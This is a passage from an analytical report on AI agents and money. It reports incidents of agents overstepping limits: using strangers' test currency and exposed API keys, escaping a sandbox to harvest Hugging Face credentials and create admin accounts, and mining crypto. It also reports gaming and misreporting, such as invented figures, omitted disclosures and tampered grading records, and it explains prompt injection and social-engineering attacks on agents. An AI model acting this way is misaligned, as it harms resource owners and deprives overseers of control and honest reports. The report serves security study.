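Each model almost certainly passes some tasks reliably and usually fails others. If every attempt had an independent 57.2% chance of success, all three attempts at a task would succeed only about 19% of the time (0.572³). The actual rate is much higher, and differences in ability between models explain only part of the gap. If each model were equally good at all 15 tasks, the rate could reach about 31% at most, and only if every model scored either as high as the best or as low as the worst. The actual scores are closer together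 than that, so the limit is lower still.

That is better for buyers than random failure, because people could learn which purchases to delegate. They would need to see more than one success, though, because Visa says models often failed a task they had already passed.

### What Visa's result leaves out

The test stops before checkout, so no agent entered a card number or placed an order. Visa plans to add those steps. The current results measure whether an agent understands what to buy, but an agent that passes might still fail to complete the purchase.

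Visa also sells services for agent payments, and its announcement presents them as a way to build trust in agents. Visa would benefit if people thought agents were promising but risky without a trusted payment company, and its results fit that message. That is no reason to doubt the numbers, especially as Visa has put replays of the attempts online. But secure payment would not fix the failures in this test, such as buying the wrong television because the agent never asked about the family videos.

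Two months earlier, Visa's own product chief, Forestell (2026), had written in *Your AI Just Bought You a Couch. Are You Okay with That?* that AI models could already find products and navigate online shops quite well, so their abilities were not the obstacle. A 42.8% failure rate on the part of shopping that comes before payment is hard to reconcile with that claim.

A test by the wholesale site Alibaba.com, which also has an interest in the subject, supports the same conclusion. The test covered 13 models and 107 tasks taken from merchants' work, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Test Shows Where AI Agents Break Down*. The best model, Claude Opus 5, finished 61.7% of the tasks. The agents had the most trouble with tasks that required them to track information over many steps, such as working out the full cost of importing a product or handling a dispute over a return.

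### Two agents with a real credit card

Around Black Friday 2026, the advertising group Dentsu gave a credit card to two consumer agents, OpenAI's Dot and Meta's Muse, and told them to buy toys, running gear and kitchen appliances from four large American retailers. Dentsu set price limits of $80 for toys and $150 for shoes and appliances. The agents placed 22 orders totaling $1,845.64, or about $84 per order, according to Marketing Brew's *What happened when an agency gave AI agents access*.

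The agents could evidently complete purchases, but much of the trouble came from companies that could not tell them from thieves or unwanted bots. The bank flagged four transactions as possible fraud, and a person at Dentsu had to clear each one before the test could continue. One retailer blocked all 158 of the agents' requests to view its site, and another let through only three of nearly 150, so an agent can fail to buy anything even with a valid card and its owner's permission.

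The agents also compared few brands. On eight of the ten tasks that didn't specify a brand, Muse considered only one. Dot averaged fewer than two brands per task. This resembles the tendency to accept the first offer in Microsoft's simulation, although Dentsu tested only two agents and was studying how brands can get chosen. Muse also waited until Black Friday to buy and paid $14.32 more than it would have earlier in the week.

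### How much people really buy this way

Real purchases by agents still add up to little. Mastercard's chief executive, Michael Miebach, told investors in autumn 2026 that it was "early days" and that the numbers were rising every week but were not yet significant overall, The Paypers reports. In early December, after the Black Friday sales, the company's head of investor relations said agent purchases were still not material, according to MarketBeat's *Mastercard Sees Healthy Q4 Spending, but Stronger Dollar Adds Revenue Headwind*. Mastercard sells agent payment services, so it had little reason to understate the numbers.

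A year earlier, Visa had predicted that millions of consumers would use agents to make purchases by the 2026 holiday season. Small Business Trends' *Visa Leads Push for AI-Powered Shopping as Secure Transactions Take Off* reports that Visa's pilot projects had handled only "hundreds" of such purchases at the time. Mastercard's statements are consistent with Visa's prediction. If five million people each let an agent make one $80 purchase, the total would be $400 million, which a global card network could still call immaterial.

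Much larger figures usually count broader uses of AI in shopping. PYMNTS estimates that about 132 million American adults have bought a product with AI's help, but that can include anyone who asked a chatbot for a recommendation and then bought the product themselves.

In surveys, people also trust AI more to advise them than to pay for them. Visa (2026) reported in September that only 23% of US consumers trusted AI to handle payments for them, although 72% had used an AI assistant. In an earlier Visa report, people were three times as likely to let AI compare prices as to let it complete a purchase, according to FF News' *Visa Defines the Next Era of Commerce*. Half of American adults in a SEON survey were uncomfortable with agents using their card details, according to The Paypers' *Visa launches benchmark for AI shopping agents*.

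Survey answers seem to depend heavily on the question and on who is answering. In Visa's September survey, 61% said they would trust Visa to handle purchases by agents, a finding that serves Visa's interests. In Brazil, 67% told Visa they were very or extremely confident about letting agents buy for them, according to Veja's *Agentes de IA naufragam em teste de compras autônomas promovido pela Visa*. The Brazilian and American figures come from separate surveys with different wording, so they can't show whether Brazilians are really three times as trusting as Americans.

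Trusting an agent with a payment is also a smaller step than letting it buy something unseen. A person could trust an agent to pay but still want to check the basket first. The employees in Project Deal had let agents buy for them with no chance to check anything, and 46% of those asked said they would pay for such a service. They were volunteers at an AI company, risking a $100 budget from their employer.

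## Have agents taken money, computing power or keys that nobody gave them?

In the purchases described so far, the people whose money the agents spent had agreed to it. In several incidents made public in 2026, agents used funds, keys or computers whose owners had agreed to nothing, and nobody had told the agents to take them. (Thefts that a person plans and an agent carries out are a separate matter.)

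Most of the documented cases come from OpenAI, which in September 2026 adopted a regular procedure for reporting its own models' misbehaviour. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI cautions that these are individual instances and don't show how often its models misbehave. The cases also can't show whether OpenAI's models are worse than others, because a company that publishes such cases will look worse than one that doesn't.

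### A stranger's test currency

On 26 June 2026, a research model from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol family was working on a cryptocurrency trading prototype during internal training. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own*, the model had to update the trading calculator and the database, and replace placeholder addresses with working smart contracts on Sepolia. Sepolia is a public test network where developers try out contracts before putting them on the Ethereum blockchain. Developers pay a fee to publish a contract on Sepolia, as they do on Ethereum, but they pay it in a test currency with no market value.

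Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* reports that the model was allowed to publish new contracts if it couldn't find existing ones. The job required a payment, but Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* reports that OpenAI had not supplied a wallet with funds in it or given the model permission to spend from an account it found by itself.

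According to The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent*, the model first tried to get free test currency from faucets, but got none. It then checked 362 addresses belonging to accounts whose recovery phrases were public, and found one with enough test currency. Its reasoning included the question of whether using such keys and funds was ethical, and described the funds as "effectively abandoned" and the currency as "valueless". The model then signed the transaction with the account's private key, and the account paid the fee. The model did not move any currency to another wallet.

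The model's final summary left out where the money had come from. Engadget says the model hid the act. Tom's Hardware suggests that it may have seen nothing left to explain, having already justified the payment to itself. The quoted passages fit this milder reading at least as well, because in them the model justifies the payment but never mentions what to tell OpenAI. Someone reading the summary would not have learned about the payment. OpenAI found it on 25 September, three months later, while reviewing earlier activity.

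No real money was lost, but the currency was arguably not valueless. The model had just failed to get any from the sites that give it away, and the account's owner might have had the same trouble replacing it. The recovery phrase was public, but that didn't give the model permission to take the currency. OpenAI concluded that the model substituted its own judgment about likely harm for the account holder's consent.

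The case can't show whether the model would have done the same with real money. The model argued that the currency had no value and that anyone could have taken the funds at any time. Only the second reason would apply equally to real money.

### An exposed key for a routine question

In a second OpenAI case, a model looking up earnings figures for a county in California searched public code repositories for exposed API keys and used one without authorisation. When the key did not get it the figures, the model made them up and presented them as data from the source the user had asked for, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). OpenAI discovered the case on 25 May 2026, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*.

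A single request probably cost the key's owner little or nothing. The invented figures were likely the greater harm, because someone might have relied on them. But an agent that treats a found key as usable could run up a much larger bill on a longer job. Such charges can grow quickly, as they did for one small company whose Gemini account was charged $82,314.

*OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) reports that this case and the five others published with it arose largely while OpenAI was developing and testing its systems, so they are weak evidence about what a paying customer's agent would do if asked the same question.

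### Credentials in the Hugging Face incident

Agents took far more in July 2026, during an OpenAI test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. The agents decided that Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets, might hold the test's answers. According to OpenAI's technical report, they got out of their sandbox and collected credentials from several owners.

| What the agents used | Whose it was | What they did with it |
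|---|---|---|
| 14 user credentials exposed in a public dataset | Hugging Face users | Confirmed that they worked and shared them with other agents |
| An exposed credential for a storage account | A user of a company that OpenAI calls "Organization 1" | Stored attack files and more credentials in the account |
| A rented computing environment | A customer of the cloud company Modal | Ran code in it and sent requests from it |
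| Credentials for internal systems | Hugging Face | Reached its private network, cloud accounts, code and staff messaging |
| 41 production workers, the units that serve datasets | Hugging Face | Ran their own commands on them |
| Administrator access to a software server | OpenAI | Created administrator accounts, 22 of which OpenAI later removed |

The agents therefore took computing power as well as keys. They also downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on a single worker to controlling parts of several groups of servers.

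OpenAI had meant the test environment to be cut off from the internet. It had also turned off the filters that block dangerous requests in its products, to measure the models' full capabilities. Neither model had the standing instructions or the automatic review of risky actions that customers' agents get. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

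There had been warnings since May, when agents in other training runs used exposed Hugging Face credentials, first to look for a missing file and later to create a repository and a small web application. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator access to the software server. It took the server offline, made some repairs and resumed the tests two days later.

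Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials. Martin says instead that Hugging Face informed OpenAI weeks after the hack. OpenAI's account is more detailed and its dates leave a gap of only about a week, but OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying it made the discovery itself.

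OpenAI responded by rebuilding the affected servers and stopping all training and use of the main model. Outside investigators then used a lot of inference to read what the agents had written. METR (2026) estimates that the independent review used about $400,000 in API credits.

That review gives the central part of OpenAI's account some support from outside the company. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that they spent six days at OpenAI and that the company removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. But the period they reviewed ended on 13 July, and almost all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later. The review therefore doesn't cover the use of exposed credentials in May or a further break-in on 19 July, when agents running on a different model found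 key material left over from the earlier attack and used it to become administrators again.

### Mined coins and false names

The case closest to an agent making money for itself involves ROME, an agent that researchers affiliated with Alibaba trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that scores well on tasks. In the paper that introduced ROME, its developers report that the agent used some of their graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency, although no prompt had asked it to. Mining means doing calculations for a blockchain in return for newly issued coins, so the agent was turning its developers' computing power into spendable currency.

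The developers discovered the mining after Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. They first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a break-in. They then compared the times of the alerts with their training records and found that the traffic occurred while the agent was running code. They say the mining raised their costs and took computing power away from training.

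The evidence for this claim is thin. The developers describe the incident in a short passage of a long technical paper about something else, and they don't say how many coins were mined. The matching times link the traffic to the agent's activity, but they don't show that the agent intended to mine. Software packages on the internet sometimes contain hidden mining programs, so an agent that installs many packages could start one by accident. If the agent did choose to mine, where the coins went matters most. Coins sent to a wallet that the agent had created and could access later would be much stronger evidence that it could obtain money for itself than coins sent to an address copied from an online example.

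In UK AISI's security tests of July 2026, described earlier, agents gained access but no money. Running without the usual filters, they used false identities to open accounts that nobody had asked for. The accounts were with real companies that had not agreed to deal with a made-up person, whereas the website in the "earn or die" experiment was simulated. Opening a free account this way takes little from anyone, but it gives an agent a new credential when there are no exposed ones to find.

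### Did they do it to finish the task?

OpenAI's main explanation is that its agents took things because they were stuck. It found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, despite many attempts, and some of these may be impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board, where they shared credentials and methods. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved.

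Difficulty may not explain all of this large difference. Agents also joined the message board more often when OpenAI let them reason for longer. A task with no solution keeps an agent busy until it runs out of time, which gives it more chances to find the board.

Training had probably made this worse. In one exercise, a model had to make a post on a local social media site show a particular time, but the site had no way to set it. The model gained full control of the machine and changed the time. The grading program checked only the result, so it rewarded the model for breaking in. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model.

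The smaller cases fit the same pattern. The model with no test currency needed a fee, so it took one. In another case on IT-Online's list, a model correctly worked out which lakes were above a certain size, but the instructions asked for a citation from the web. The model uploaded its own file to the internet to cite as its source.

More persistent models are also more likely to find a way around an obstacle. Fortune (2026) reports that in May, an OpenAI model got around its sandbox to post benchmark results on the code-sharing site GitHub, though it had been told to post them only in Slack. The benchmark's instructions asked for a GitHub post, so the model was following one of two conflicting instructions. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, the model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, a step on which earlier models had given up.

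### Or because little stood in their way?

An agent that is stuck can also report that. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had removed much of what would normally have pushed the agents to do so. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into off-limits systems during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software from OpenAI's products. The automatic reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI checked.

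This is the best evidence that the setting matters, but it comes from preliminary experiments by a company with a commercial interest in the results. Even a hundredfold reduction can still leave many cases when agents run in large numbers. If 10% of research runs went out of bounds, the same reduction would leave 0.1%, or a thousand in every million.

Weak barriers do more to explain how the agents got so far than why they tried. A model that never looks for other people's keys doesn't need a filter to stop it. UK AISI has seen similar behaviour in every model it tested, from every company, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*. OpenAI's models did it more than Anthropic's. GPT-5.6 Sol noticed the rule it was breaking and carried on in at least half of its cheating attempts, so it had not misunderstood its limits in those cases.

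In the test-currency case, ordinary monitoring would have had trouble spotting the problem early, because looking up public balances is harmless and publishing a contract was part of the job. The problem was paying for the contract from someone else's account. OpenAI's own advice on models that work for long periods is to ask what outcome a series of actions is leading to, as well as whether each action is allowed.

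### Or because money and access help with almost anything?

Philosophers and AI researchers have long argued that a capable agent would seek resources whatever its goal, because money, computing power and access make most goals easier to reach. They call this instrumental convergence.

ROME provides the best support for this view, if its developers are right about what happened, because mining coins had no apparent connection with its training tasks. The Hugging Face agents also collected more access than they seem to have needed to get a single test answer. They gathered keys to the company's private network and staff messaging, and passed working credentials to agents assigned to other tasks. They also created administrator accounts on their own developer's server, and those accounts remained after the runs ended.

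But the agents didn't know where Hugging Face kept the answers, so broad access was useful even if they wanted only the answers. The AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh told Fortune in July that he saw no sign of a model pretending to pursue its task while pursuing something else. OpenAI's report, published a month later, slightly complicates that view. Some of the models had tried to tamper with their records so that the grading program would not detect their cheating. They made little attempt to mislead human reviewers, and the aim was still a good score on the test.

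Instrumental convergence is also hard to distinguish from an agent just trying to finish its task. The theory predicts that an agent with a goal will take whatever helps it reach that goal, even if it doesn't want money for its own sake. The model did this when it paid a fee with a stranger's test currency. The two explanations can be told apart only if an agent takes more than its task needs or keeps what it took for later.

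| Case | Useful for the task at hand? | More than the task needed? | Kept for later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test currency | Yes | No, it paid only the fee | No sign of it |
| Key for the county figures | Yes, though it didn't work | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| Hugging Face | Yes | Possibly | Yes, as shared credentials and accounts |
| ROME | No apparent use | Yes, if deliberate | Unknown |

The two cases in which the agents' purpose is clearest show the least sign of hoarding. Of the four cases, only Hugging Face clearly shows agents keeping access for later, though they shared it with other agents trying to pass the same test. None of the four shows an agent building up money it could spend freely. ROME might have done so, but its developers haven't published enough for outsiders to check.

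The effect of OpenAI's standing instructions is also some evidence against a strong general drive to gather resources. A change of instructions and software cut the behaviour a hundredfold, which would be surprising if agents gathered resources whatever they were doing. But the models may have behaved better because the new set-up looked more like one that somebody was watching.

Ordinary incident records can't show whether agents take things they don't need for a task, because in nearly all of them the agent was stuck and what it took looked like a way to finish. A better experiment would give an agent a task it could easily finish with its own resources, and leave someone else's funded wallet within reach. If the agent still used the wallet, or saved a copy of its key after finishing, the difficulty of the task could not explain it.

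## How do agents lose the money and keys they are given?

Agents that hold money or credentials can also lose them, and the owner usually bears the cost. The documented losses have four causes:

- Someone deceives the agent into making a payment or revealing a credential.
- The agent is careless, and wastes money or publishes a password although nobody is attacking it.
- The software around the agent has a hole in it, so a stranger can give the agent orders.
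- A thief breaks into an account or server by ordinary means, and the model plays no part.

A model that is harder to fool would reduce losses from deception, but it would do little to prevent losses when the owner leaves the server unsecured.

### How an outsider's text redirects an agent

Prompt injection works because a language model reads its instructions and data in one stream of text.

1. The scaffolding sends the model this request, along with the developer's standing instructions and a list of possible actions.
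2. The model writes a command to open a shop's page.
3. The scaffolding loads the page and adds its text to the model's next input, after the request.
4. The seller has put a sentence in the product description telling AI agents to choose this shoe. The model receives that sentence in the same stream as the owner's request.
5. The model writes its next action on the basis of all this text. If it follows the seller's sentence, it orders the wrong shoe, and the scaffolding carries out the order like any other.

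Well-written conventional software keeps commands separate from data. A shop's website, for example, displays a product description without executing any commands it contains. Agents blur the line between data and code, as the security journalist Krebs (2026) puts it.

Developers train models to rank the owner's instructions above anything in a web page. This helps a good deal, but it is a learned tendency and can fail. An agent also can't ignore every outside instruction, because it needs to follow some of them to do its task. To finish a purchase, for example, it has to follow the checkout page's instruction to "enter the delivery address".

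An attacker's text can also reach an agent through sources other than web pages. Mao and colleagues list news feeds, the names of crypto tokens, and messages from other agents as possibilities. If the agent keeps notes between jobs, the text can end up in them and affect purchases weeks later, after the original source is gone.

### Why three abilities are dangerous together

The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for three abilities that together make an agent easy to rob. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* lists them as reading private data, taking in content from untrusted sources, and sending information out.

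This kind of theft requires all three abilities. The thief puts instructions in untrusted content that the agent reads, and the agent follows them by getting the private data and sending it to the thief in an outgoing message. An agent that can read its owner's passwords and a stranger's email, but can't send anything, has no way to pass the passwords on.

Useful agents tend to have all three. OpenClaw, a free agent program released in November 2025, runs on the user's computer and can work with their files, messages and online accounts. Rekt News reports that a researcher obtained an OpenClaw user's private key in five minutes by sending an email.

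The trifecta describes how secrets leak, but an agent can lose money with only two of those abilities. If it reads untrusted pages and can pay, a seller can write text that influences the payment, even if the agent reveals nothing private.

### Cass

In 2026 the British mathematician and broadcaster Hannah Fry published a video about an OpenClaw agent that she and two colleagues had tried out on everyday jobs. According to Claw Times, which quotes the video, they gave the agent a credit card and social media access, and let it name itself. It chose Cass, short for Cassandra.

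Cass did some of the work well. It found the right address for a complaint about a pothole and wrote to Fry's Member of Parliament, though it signed Fry's name without her permission.

Cass did worse when it tried to buy 50 paper clips. It found a good offer, but the shop's defences against bots stopped it from paying. It kept trying, and the attempts cost more than $100 in model tokens. Fry says in the video that Cass "spent hundreds of dollars on paper clips", but the money went on inference and Cass never bought any clips.

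The bill grew so large because Cass sent the whole chat history with every request. If each step adds *k* model tokens to the history, the total over *n* steps is:

total = k × n(n + 1) / 2

If each step adds 2,000 tokens and the model rereads all the earlier steps, 100 steps use about 10 million tokens and 200 steps use about 40 million. At an assumed price of $5 per million, those runs cost roughly $50 and $200, so doubling the steps quadruples the cost. A provider's discount for repeated text would lower both figures. A person would have given up on buying a packet of paper clips within minutes, but nothing in this loop compares the cost of another attempt with the value of the goods.

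Fry's team then told Cass to sell novelty mugs. Cass designed one and opened an online shop without being told how. When the team said they would switch it off unless it made a sale by morning, it sent promotional messages to many people, including the Science Museum and a technology journalist, but made no money.

In the last test, the team added "George", supposedly a software engineer, to a WhatsApp group with Cass and told Cass not to share anything sensitive with him. George was Fry, using a second phone number. He told Cass that its memory was about to disappear and that only full disclosure could restore it. Cass gave him its API keys, usernames and passwords, and put them on a public website. Highload's *Агент OpenClaw отримав кредитну картку*, a Ukrainian report, describes the same sequence of events.

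George made his request openly, without hiding text in a web page, in a chat where Cass already had a warning that named him. The reporters who persuaded the *Wall Street Journal*'s vending machine to give away its stock didn't need hidden text either. Cass's model received both the owner's rule and George's story as text, so the rule could influence whether the model shared the keys but couldn't prevent it from sharing them.

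No thief took part, but the website was real, and anyone who found it could have copied the keys before the team replaced them. One staged conversation isn't enough to tell how often the trick would work, but it took very little skill.

### A signed purchase can still be the wrong one

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to stop anyone from altering a purchase after the customer has approved it. It uses three records called mandates, which are signed so that any later change can be detected. The first states what the customer wants, the second lists the exact contents and price of the basket, and the third authorises the payment.

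Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, tested whether a merchant could manipulate an agent's product ranking before anyone signs. They built a shopping system on the protocol from four Gemini 2.5 Flash agents and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. In ten ordinary runs, it gave no product undue priority. Posing as a dishonest merchant, they then added an instruction to one product's description telling the agent to rank that product first. It came first in all ten runs, and in six of them it clearly conflicted with what the customer had asked for, such as a particular brand. Every mandate was still valid, because a signature proves only that the basket is the one the customer approved.

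Ten successes in ten runs would still be possible if the true success rate were as low as about 70%. In Microsoft's simulated market, described earlier, the same Gemini model mostly resisted such text, so the rate evidently depends on how the attacker phrases it and how the system is built. AP2's basic procedure also requires the customer to approve the basket. A customer who asked for one brand might notice a different one at that point, but an owner who lets the agent buy alone loses that chance.

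In the study's other attack, a dishonest customer tried to get other customers' data by talking to the agents. This worked in two of ten runs, and in three more the system partly attempted to fetch the data. In one of the failures, the system accepted the customer's claim to be someone else and didn't check it again. With so few runs, the attack's true success rate could be from about 3% to 56%.

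Debi and colleagues attribute both the rankings result and the data leak to limits of the protocol. That is fair for the rankings, but the leak may have more to do with their own system, which let an agent look up other customers' records.

Mao and colleagues separate attacks in which outside text causes a payment from attacks in which it gives access to the key that signs payments. The false ranking is the first kind and leads to one bad purchase, while someone who gets a key can keep spending until the owner notices and replaces it. Their survey describes 12 paths, including these two, by which a failure in one part of a system causes damage in another, but the evidence for them is uneven. They list three works that directly support the path from text to payment and only one for the path from text to key, and they call two of the other paths speculative.

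They also argue that traditional ways of protecting keys assume the holder is a human who can recognise and resist a trick. Humans often fall for phishing too, but a thief who finds wording that works on one agent can try it on every other agent that runs on the same model.

### How often attacks succeed

Developers now publish figures on this in their system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, compares several companies' models on a test by the security firm Gray Swan. It counts an attack as successful if at least one of 15 attempts works, which is the same idea as pass@10 except that here a low score is good. These are the figures given by Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*:

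| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

An attacker succeeded more often with one attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol (3.1%) than with 15 against Opus 5. Anthropic chose to publish this comparison, in which its own models did best, so it calls for some caution, but an outside firm designed the test. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra came out later and were not included.

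The result also depends on where the agent works and which safeguards are on. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that attackers hijacked Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser in 31.5% of attempts without extra safeguards and 0.5% with them. VentureBeat also reports that when an earlier model, Opus 4.6, operated a computer through its screen, an attacker who could make 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

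Opus 5 did better still in the browser. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. This is a real improvement, but if attackers could break about 2% of such scenarios, a test of 129 would still find no successful attacks roughly one time in 14. The test also covers only attacks that the testers thought of.

OpenAI's figures are harder to compare with Anthropic's. The GPT-5.5 card reported results for one setting, known attacks that arrive through the model's connections to outside services. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when an attack came directly through the chat, but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content. Agents that shop or read email mostly encounter attacks through tools and outside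 content.

In a contest that Gray Swan ran with government institutes and several AI companies, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to take over AI agents without the user noticing. The attackers could change their approach, and Dziemian (2026), writing for Gray Swan, reports that they succeeded against all 13 models tested.

### What a 1% success rate means

Suppose 1% of attacks on an agent succeed, and the agent meets 100 of them. If the attacks are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

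1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

To keep the total risk over 100 attacks below 1%, each one could succeed no more than about once in 10,000 times.

Real attack attempts are not fully independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for strong attacks on that model of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates for ten and 100 attempts would have been about 38% and 99%. The actual rates are probably lower because some attacks never work on a given model, however often the attacker repeats them. An agent that reads pages by 100 different attackers may be closer to the independent case than one that faces the same attacker 100 times.

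Only pages and messages that contain an attack count towards the 100, and most pages contain none. An agent that reads 10,000 pages a year would reach 100 only if 1% of them contained an attack.

For a company with many customers, it hardly matters whether attacks succeed independently of each other. If 100,000 customers' agents each meet one attack, and 1% of attacks succeed, the company should expect about 1,000 successes. How much harm they do depends on what the agents can spend or reveal. It is harder to recover from a crypto payment, which can't be reversed, than from a wrongly chosen pair of shoes, which the customer can return.

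Willison (2026) reaches the same conclusion about an assistant that withstood 6,000 attempted attacks. He agrees that training has made these attacks much harder, but he still advises against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through. Schneier thinks prevention is impossible in the general case, and OpenAI has conceded that the problem may never be fully solved.

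### Losses with no attacker

Some agents expose credentials without being prompted to. In *Claude “Hacked” My Website (But It Didn’t Go Rogue)*, Furze describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for a tool that would upload drafts to his website. The agent opened the site's administration page in his browser and created a new password for itself, with all his administrator rights. It then displayed the password in full on the screen while trying to store it on another of his computers. He happened to be watching from his phone.

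Nobody seems to have misused that password. But the agent had created a credential with far more access than a tool for uploading drafts needs, and left a readable copy in its own output. Such output often ends up in logs, which people share when they ask for help.

The networking company Cisco says there have been reports of OpenClaw leaking API keys in plain text, according to LLRX's *Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026).

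An agent that reveals the keys to its crypto wallet can lose everything in it, because anyone who sees the keys can take the money. An agent called Owockibot published its wallet keys and lost about $2,100. This was carelessness, unless somebody had talked the agent into publishing them. The loss was small, but it would have been larger if the wallet had held more.

Agents have also wasted or misdirected money while trying to fulfil honest requests, as with Claudius's invented payment account and Cass's paper clips. Even a perfect defence against prompt injection would not have prevented either case.

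### The METR key theft

On 31 August, METR (2026) disclosed the largest loss in this section. In March, one of its researchers had been running agents on a personal rented server and controlling them through a web application, which was on the public internet behind a Google login. An AI had written the application from the researcher's descriptions, and a fault in it switched off the login check without any warning. For several days, anyone who found the address could use the agents.

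METR suspects that the attacker found the application by searching public lists of new websites for names that suggested language models or agents. The attacker then asked an agent for its API key, and the agent supplied it. The attacker also added a login credential to the server, which allowed them to return later.

Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to consume model credit worth about $600,000. The models' developer had given METR this credit for free, so the figure is the credit's commercial value and not METR's financial loss, as Infosecurity Magazine points out.

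That comes to about $29,000 a day. The small company with the stolen Gemini key lost money even faster, at about $41,000 a day, but its bill was about 455 times its normal monthly spending, which is hard to miss. METR missed the theft partly because its researchers regularly run tests that use enormous numbers of model tokens and were used to seeing meaningless error messages about usage limits. Its internal dashboard also did not show all staff the requests that the provider had rejected for exceeding those limits. And because METR wasn't paying for the credit, no budget ran out. At the time, keys of this type could not be given a spending cap.

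The attacker didn't need a clever story to get the key from the agent. The login was supposed to ensure that only the researcher could give orders, and once it failed, the attacker looked like the owner. A model that refused to print keys would probably have been only a small obstacle, since the attacker had enough control of the server to add a login to it.

Many other agents run on machines that strangers can reach. The law firm Mishcon de Reya cites a scan by the security company Bitdefender that found more than 135,000 copies of OpenClaw exposed on the internet, many with their default settings. An exposed copy may still require a password, so the number that anyone could have taken over is smaller. Rekt News says researchers found hundreds with no login.

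Agents can also lose money through compromised tools. Mao and colleagues describe attacks in which the model chooses the right payment but a compromised tool then changes it, for instance by replacing the recipient. Anyone who checked the agent's reasoning afterwards would see nothing wrong with it.

### aixbt and ordinary breaches

In March 2025 aixbt, an account that posts about cryptocurrency and claims to be an AI agent, lost 55.5 ether, worth about $100,000. The account at first posted that it "got baited into sending 55.5 ETH to anon", according to Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K*. People often cite the case as proof that strangers can talk an agent out of its money.

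Someone connected with the project said instead that a hacker had got into a secure dashboard and queued two malicious replies, which led to the transfer, and that nobody had manipulated the agent. The account then stopped posting about bait and promised better security after a move to new servers.

The account's first version of events is poor evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible story about something it has no record of. The account also put the loss at 30 ether at one point. The team was better placed to know, but it had a motive to blame the dashboard, since a breach is easier to fix and less embarrassing than an agent that gives money to strangers. If the team is right, the hacker supplied the replies and the model had no chance to refuse. The case therefore doesn't show that anyone deceived an agent.

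Thieves can also steal keys from the companies that process an agent's text. Between July and November 2026, the security firm Dragos sent AI providers nearly two million prompts containing fake passwords and keys, then watched for attempts to use them. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that data leaked from at least three providers. In the worst case, thieves stole a couple of hundred fake keys for Amazon's cloud service, tried some within hours, and made tens of thousands of requests with them. Real customers' prompts had gone through the same systems.

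The scaffolding usually sends the whole history to the model provider at every step, so if an agent carelessly includes a key in its output once, every later request sends it again. Keeping the key out of the model's input and output prevents this kind of leak.

METR has also faced more conventional attacks. In May 2026, attackers who seemed to be after money tried to log in to its systems with passwords leaked from other sites, scanned its new services and sent phishing messages to its staff. They used agents to search for weaknesses faster, but most of these methods would work against an organisation with no agents of its own. METR found no sign that they obtained private data.

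Most published measurements are about prompt injection, but METR's loss did not depend on a hidden instruction, and neither did aixbt's, if aixbt's team is right. Deception may still cost more than the known cases suggest, because it is harder to spot than a stolen key, which leaves unexplained usage that somebody eventually investigates. A customer whose agent followed a seller's hidden text gets a valid receipt and usable shoes, and may never find out that the agent would otherwise have bought a better pair.

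## Have criminals built agents that pay for themselves with stolen keys?

Criminals can use a stolen model provider key to run agents that look for more keys. According to Amazon, at least one criminal operation was doing this by late 2026. People directed the operation, and it is unclear whether stolen keys covered its whole inference bill.

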